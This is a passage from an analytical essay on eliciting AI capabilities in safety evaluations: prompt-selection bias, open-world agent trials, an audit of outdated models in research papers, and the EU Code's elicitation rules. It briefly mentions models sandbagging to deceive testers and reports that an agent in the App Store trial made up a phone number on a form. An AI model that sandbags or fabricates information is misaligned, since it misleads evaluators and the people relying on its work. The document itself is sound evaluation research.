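There is a good argument for including the missing facts anyway, because people who use models for specialist work can paste handbooks, textbooks and files into a prompt. A business that keeps private rules on file, like those in Tian and colleagues' tasks, would learn nothing useful from an agent scoring zero without seeing them. Similarly, a safety test for misuse that leaves out documents could be falsely reassuring if an attacker could easily find the right manual.

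The argument against giving the model a reference document is that a high score may owe more to the document than to the model. Suppose a model answers 10% of questions correctly without a laboratory handbook and 62% with it, while technicians with the handbook and no model answer 60%. These technicians hardly need the model, so in a safety test, restricting it would do little to stop people who could get nearly as far with the document alone. A tester can separate the document's contribution from the model's only by also testing people who have the document but not the model.

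Both arguments are sound, and the choice between them depends on what the model's real users could supply. For example, hospital staff have the laboratory's private equation, but a patient at home doesn't. Testers don't need to decide which score shows the model's true ability if they report the scores with and without the equation and say what each prompt contained.

According to *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, a safety test's score is an upper bound only if the testing team is at least as capable as the people who might misuse the model. A hundred full-time contractors probably have more skill and time than any lone terrorist, but they don't have more than the whole community of programmers who might modify an openly published model. That community's methods also keep improving, so the developer would have to repeat the test. AISI's protocol likewise distinguishes malicious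 users by their technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources.

Subject knowledge is probably the hardest of these to judge. The specialists who chose SciPredict's background knew the field, but a novice with the same library wouldn't know which facts to put in the prompt. A malicious specialist may therefore be able to get the gains from expert background when a novice can't. A larger token budget, by contrast, requires only money. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator.

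Feedback can also be a form of supplied knowledge. In one condition of the study of larger budgets, the model received feedback on whether each submission was correct. Repeated submissions then raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam by 25.2 percentage points, compared with 9.3 without it. A programmer can often provide this feedback by running the code, but someone who asks an expert question because they don't know the answer has no way to provide it.

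### When the best of many prompts looks too good

A tester who keeps trying new prompts can raise a score by luck. Suppose that 20 prompts are equally good and that the model's true accuracy with each is 60%. With 200 questions, each measured score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 pp. Some scores will land above 60% and some below, and the tester will report the highest. On average, the highest of *k* scores exceeds the true accuracy by about

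m × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where m is the average of the highest of *k* random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For 20 draws, m is 1.87, so the best prompt appears to score about 66.5%. The tester seems to have found an elicitation gap of 6.5 pp, but there is no gap.

This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, as they would be if each prompt had its own questions. In practice, testers use the same questions for every prompt, so an easy set raises all the scores together and doesn't help any one prompt stand out. If the errors have a correlation of *r*, the excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r).

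| Prompts tried | Excess with independent errors (pp) | Excess with a correlation of 0.5 (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 6.1 |

The tester can correct for this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and measuring its score on another. In this example, the winning prompt would average 60% on the new questions. If some prompts really were better than others, the winner would keep part of its lead, and the new score would show how much. Splitting the questions makes the final score less precise. If the tester has only 200 questions and sets aside half of them, the standard error rises to 4.9 pp.

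Under METR's guidelines, the tester improves the configuration on a development set, then scores it on a separate test set. The tester treats a much higher score on the development set as a warning sign. METR's GPT-4 study also used tasks that played no part in developing its agents.

The guidelines allow testers to rerun a task from the test set after fixing a spurious cause of failure, which can raise scores by chance. If a model passes each task half the time and the tester repeats ten failed runs after repairing a tool, about five will pass even if the repair did nothing. Repeating an equal number of successful runs would show how much of the improvement was luck.

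Choosing the best answer to each question raises scores in a similar way. In the study of larger budgets, a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model had no feedback and couldn't tell which one was. Counting only the first or last submission lowered results on most tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Results on SWE-Bench Pro did not drop, because models kept their correct answers. A small trial suggests that another language model could often pick out the right submission on some tests, in which case a real user could use more of the measured ability.

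### Average performance and best-case performance

Most tests measure how often a model succeeds across many tasks. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that this is the wrong measure for early warning, which requires knowing what an agent can do under favourable conditions. An agent may fail a standard test because a website blocks it with a check for human users, or because a server limits its requests. A person could solve either problem in a minute, but could not do so for hundreds of tasks. Standard tests can also overstate a model's ability, because developers can train models on very similar tasks.

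As an alternative, Kapoor and colleagues propose giving an agent one long task in the real world, helping it past obstacles unrelated to the ability in question, and studying the full record of what it did. In their first trial, Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied.

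People stepped in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a crash in the harness and once because the agent had lost track of where its login details were. An automatic test might have recorded a failure at any of these points. The record also revealed problems that would not have been visible in the final result. The agent made up a phone number to fill in a form, and Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing.

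The trial shows that the task was possible for the agent, but gives very little information about how often it would succeed. With one success in one attempt, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend reporting the success rate for a given cost or number of attempts where possible. They also accept that such trials can't rank models, because results may vary more between runs of one agent than between two agents. The human help also makes the result harder to interpret, because someone has to decide which obstacles were unrelated to the agent's ability.

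A model with a low success rate can still be useful to someone who can try again and recognise a success. An agent that breaks into a test network in 5% of attempts would fail most standard tests, but an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of getting in at least once. In contrast, a doctor who asks whether a patient's calcium is low usually acts on a single answer, and would have no way to tell which of 50 answers was right.

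## Audits of published evaluations and the rules on elicitation

Most people learn what language models can do from published studies, so it matters which models researchers test and how. In *Frontier Lag*, revised in September 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. They found that researchers usually test models that are behind the best available and do not report many of the settings they used. The size of the lag is uncertain because few papers give test dates. Companies that develop the most advanced models face a stricter standard, since EU rules now cover how thoroughly they elicit a model's abilities.

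### How far behind the tested models are

The audit uses an index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For each paper,

gap = index of the best model available on the test date − index of the best model in the paper

The index takes each model's highest score on each benchmark across different settings, so the gap reflects only the choice of model. A study that gave the best available model bare questions, with no reasoning and no tools, would have a gap of zero.

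Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate the gap for 12,668 papers, and the median was 10.45 points, compared with 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. When Gringras and Salahshoor had no test date for a paper, they usually assumed that the tests took place 180 days before publication. They would therefore date the tests in a paper published on 1 December 2025 to early June 2025. If those tests actually took place in December 2024, the audit would compare the tested model with models that did not yet exist.

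| Assumed test date, if none is known | Median gap (points) |
|---|---|
| Day of publication | 14.84 |
| 180 days earlier (main analysis) | 10.45 |
| 365 days earlier | 3.83 |
| No assumption: only the 746 papers with a stated date | 3.52 |

About 94% of the papers in the main analysis have an estimated date, so the headline figure depends heavily on the 180-day rule. The median gap for the 746 papers with stated dates is only a third as large. Researchers may typically publish about a year after testing, in which case the rule exaggerates the lag, or those who record their dates may also tend to choose newer models. Applying the rule to the 746 papers and comparing the results with their stated dates would help to distinguish these explanations.

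The median gap was positive under every assumption, and so was its growth over time. In the main analysis it grew by 4.07 points a year, while the best models improved by about 12.5. Researchers were moving to better models, but more slowly than developers released them. (The paper's abstract gives 10.85 points and 5.53 points a year, which seem to be left over from an earlier version.)

Unclear model names add uncertainty. The main analysis treats "ChatGPT" without a version as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Choosing a version by date instead lowers the median gap to 9.01.

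A separate analysis covers 4,014 papers that tested one model when a stronger one from the same family, released within 90 days of it, was available. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points, but 2,588 of the papers involve the same pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose recorded release dates are exactly 90 days apart. Moving GPT-4's date by one day to match OpenAI's excludes that pair and lowers the median to 8.54 points.

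### What the papers leave out

Gringras and Salahshoor had DeepSeek V4 Flash extract the test settings from the 4,766 papers whose full text they could obtain.

| Detail | Share of full texts that give it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.1% |
| Whether reasoning was on (papers on reasoning models) | 21.2% |
| Test date | 18.4% |
| Harness | 8.9% |
| Whether the model had tools (papers on models that can use them) | 5.6% |
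| Every setting that applies to the model | 1.2% |

Of the details audited, papers report prompting strategy most often, but a paper counts as reporting it even if it only describes the strategy, for example as zero-shot. Readers need the full prompt because, as earlier sections showed, a required answer line or a single separator can change a score. An earlier audit by Ko and colleagues, which Gringras and Salahshoor cite, covered 159 medical papers in leading journals, and only 49.1% gave the exact prompt. Missing details don't prove that the tests were poor, since a researcher may have used tools or high reasoning effort without mentioning it.

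About half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general instead of the model tested. DeepSeek classified about 42% this way, but it missed about a quarter of such abstracts when checked against 231 papers labelled by people. Correcting for its errors gives 52.5% (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%). The estimate is 50.2% with only one coder's labels and 58.6% with only the other's. The odds that an abstract draws such a general conclusion are rising by about 23% a year.

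A broad conclusion is sometimes justified. A study that tested ten leading models has better grounds for one than a study that tested a single old model, but the audit counts both the same way.

### Multiplying the effects of weak settings

Small losses can compound when a test falls short in several ways. If nine settings each reduce a model's performance to 95% of what it would otherwise be, and their effects are independent, the combined result is 0.95⁹, or 63%, of full performance. At 90% each, it is 39%.

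Gringras and Salahshoor apply this reasoning to SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix faults in real software. They start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% and weaken the configuration in nine steps.

| Step | Score after the step | Share retained | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 72.5% | 90% | Opus 4 replaces Opus 4.6 |
| Lower-tier model | 63.7% | 88% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaces Opus 4 |
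| Weaker harness | 33.6% | 53% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces 3.7 Sonnet |
| No tools | 23.2% | 69% | GPT-4o replaces Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same harness |
| Older version | 16.7% | 72% | Estimate from two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Another developer's model | 15.0% | 90% | Estimate from other models |
| Plain prompt | 13.0% | 87% | Estimate from mathematics and reasoning tests |
| One answer instead of a vote among several | 11.7% | 90% | Estimate from mathematics and reasoning tests |
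| Smaller budget | 10.5% | 90% | Estimate, with no direct comparison |

The final score is 13% of the starting score. Their chart ends at 9.9%, or 12% of the starting score, probably because the cited ratio for the older version is 0.68 but the table uses 0.72.

They present the calculation as an illustration, not an estimate for any real paper. They acknowledge that the factors interact; for example, more reasoning can make up for a simpler harness. They also note that the first three steps change the model as well as the setting. The fourth step has a more basic problem, because it compares two companies' models without taking any tools away.

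The table is therefore weak evidence about elicitation. Three of the steps are choices of a weaker model, and without them the share retained rises from 13% to 23%. Only the last three steps change the settings while keeping the same model. Together they retain 70%, and the effect of each is estimated from other tests.

Even the large loss from the weaker harness may be mostly due to a change of model. A source for a later step gives 33.4% as Anthropic's own result for the earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost the same as the 33.6% here. If both figures are for that version, the harness made hardly any difference. METR's comparison of harnesses on the same GPT-4 model is better evidence of how changing the harness affects scores.

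### Would a better test change the findings?

Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the studies, so, as they acknowledge, their audit can't show whether a paper's finding would change with a newer model and better elicitation. An old model may have failed a diagnostic test because it was weak, or because the case notes lacked information that any doctor would need. A newer model would help only with the first problem.

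The audit didn't find that papers with negative conclusions used older models than papers with positive ones, a pattern that might be expected if old models were producing many false negative findings. After adjustment for field, year and journal, the gap was 0.29 points smaller in the negative papers, with a 95% interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. This is only indirect evidence, because the two groups of papers tested different tasks.

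More elaborate elicitation can also lower a score. Gringras and Salahshoor cite Nori and colleagues (2024), who studied a prompting method that had improved GPT-4's results on medical tests. The same method made OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, do worse.

### A checklist for authors

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI.

| Group | What the paper should report |
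|---|---|
| Model | Exact version; provider and means of access; test dates |
| Comparison | Why the authors chose this model from its family; whether the claim concerns the best models or those in ordinary use; what the model was compared with |
| Settings | Whether reasoning was on; reasoning effort; tools and search; harness; prompting strategy |
| Results | Sampling settings and number of runs; whether the conclusions match the evidence |

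They suggest that journals reject a paper without review if it omits the exact model version, the kind of claim or the reasoning mode. Two sentences would usually be enough to report all three. In the calcium example, a hospital might write: "We tested version 2.1 of the model on 3 November 2026, with high reasoning effort and no tools. We chose it because our doctors use it, and it is not the strongest model available."

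The test date isn't among the three essential items, which is strange because so much of the audit depends on estimated dates. A separate specification for the checklist makes the date essential, along with the model version, and Gringras and Salahshoor say they have not yet reconciled the two. Authors should also publish the full prompt, because they could report a "prompting strategy" in a single word.

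### What the EU Code requires

Developers of the most advanced models have legal duties under the EU's AI Act, whereas checklists for academic authors are voluntary. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties. Its safety and security chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines model elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model's capabilities and other properties, so that testers can measure the full range it is likely to reach.

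Developers that sign the Code agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Their methods must minimise the risk of underelicitation and the risk that a model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging. The chapter's examples include adjusting the amount of computation, the tools and the harness, as well as further training and prompt engineering. It also sets two minimum requirements:

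- The testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study.
- They must match the way people are expected to use the model, for example by giving it an equivalent harness or the same tools.

The elicitation provisions don't mention supplied background. The first requirement nevertheless seems to cover documents that an attacker could easily find.

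"State of the art" is a demanding standard because it means the forefront of research, beyond what developers already accept as best practice. But the chapter sets no number for an acceptable elicitation gap, and setting one would be hard because testers can't measure how far a score could still rise.

The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Testers should have enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and access to the model version with the fewest safety restrictions. They also need engineering support to find software faults and refusals that artificially lower scores.

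### Who must follow it

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

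The safety chapter applies only to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter's chairs said they had assumed while drafting that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They did not have in mind hospitals that test a model for their own use or universities that publish benchmarks.

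The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

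The Commission may need to run its own tests to check whether a developer has elicited a model's abilities properly. A draft regulation would give the Commission's evaluators access to model weights and the same levels of access as the developer's own staff, according to a comment by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. With the weights, evaluators could train a model further, which recovered hidden abilities well in the password experiments. However, the evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), so it can probably repeat only a few of the developers' tests.

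### What developers and a government institute report

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers' published reports with the Code's elicitation requirements. The table combines its findings for three developers with the published work of Britain's AISI. The three models have since been superseded.

| Organisation | Prompts | Tools and harness | Effort |
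|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Revised after studying failures in tests related to weapons | Code editor and terminal in cybersecurity tests | Extended reasoning; five attempts in a virology test |
| OpenAI, for GPT-5 | Adapted "where relevant", with no list of the tests concerned | Tools in cybersecurity tests | 12 attempts at cybersecurity challenges |
| Google DeepMind, for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompt engineering in weapons and cybersecurity tests | Harnesses that let the model review its own work | 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests |
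| AISI | Better prompts among its elicitation methods | Tools, and software that guides repeated attempts | Up to 50 million tokens per task when estimating cybersecurity task length |

The institute found no mention of these methods for the models it examined from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Those companies may have used some of the methods without saying so.

The developers' scores are hard to compare because the number of attempts differs, a problem that Ulurmak and Kurban also found across the field. If one success is enough to pass a task, a model with a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt will pass about 18% of tasks with 10 attempts, 22% with 12 and 64% with 50.

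A list of methods also doesn't show how much each one raised the score. Two developers could both report prompt engineering even if one spent an afternoon on it and the other a month. AISI's study of larger budgets is more informative because it gives scores at several budgets, so readers can see whether performance was still rising when the test stopped.

### The cost of thorough elicitation and the case for cheap tests

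Gringras and Salahshoor report that evaluating a leading reasoning model at high effort can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as using a smaller or non-reasoning model from the same developer. They suggest that research funders pay for access to better models. High-effort runs also use more tokens. AISI's study raised the budget for Humanity's Last Exam from 64,000 to 5 million tokens per question. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, a 400-question test would cost at most $128 with the smaller budget and $10,000 with the larger one. The extra tokens raised scores considerably on Humanity's Last Exam but hardly at all on HealthBench.

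A tester can run the same cheap test on every new model, and another laboratory can afford to repeat it. A test with a plain prompt also shows what people get when they simply type a question, which may be all a hospital needs to know about patients who use a model at home.

Even under the EU Code, a developer can skip outside evaluations for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks are already judged acceptable. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on suitable "light-weight benchmarks", apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also have no other reason to expect more risk, and must allow a safety margin for measurement error.

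This rule could fail if a new model gains more from elicitation than the old one. For example, both models might score 40% with a small budget, but with a large budget the old one might reach 45% and the new one 70%. Newer models did tend to gain more from large budgets in AISI's study.

Running the expensive configuration on a random sample of the questions would be a reasonable compromise. In the example above, 100 of the 400 questions would cost at most $2,500. If one answer in five changed between right and wrong, the standard error of the gain would be about 4.5 percentage points. The tester could miss a gain of 5 points but would probably detect one of 15, and could then decide whether the full run was worth the money.
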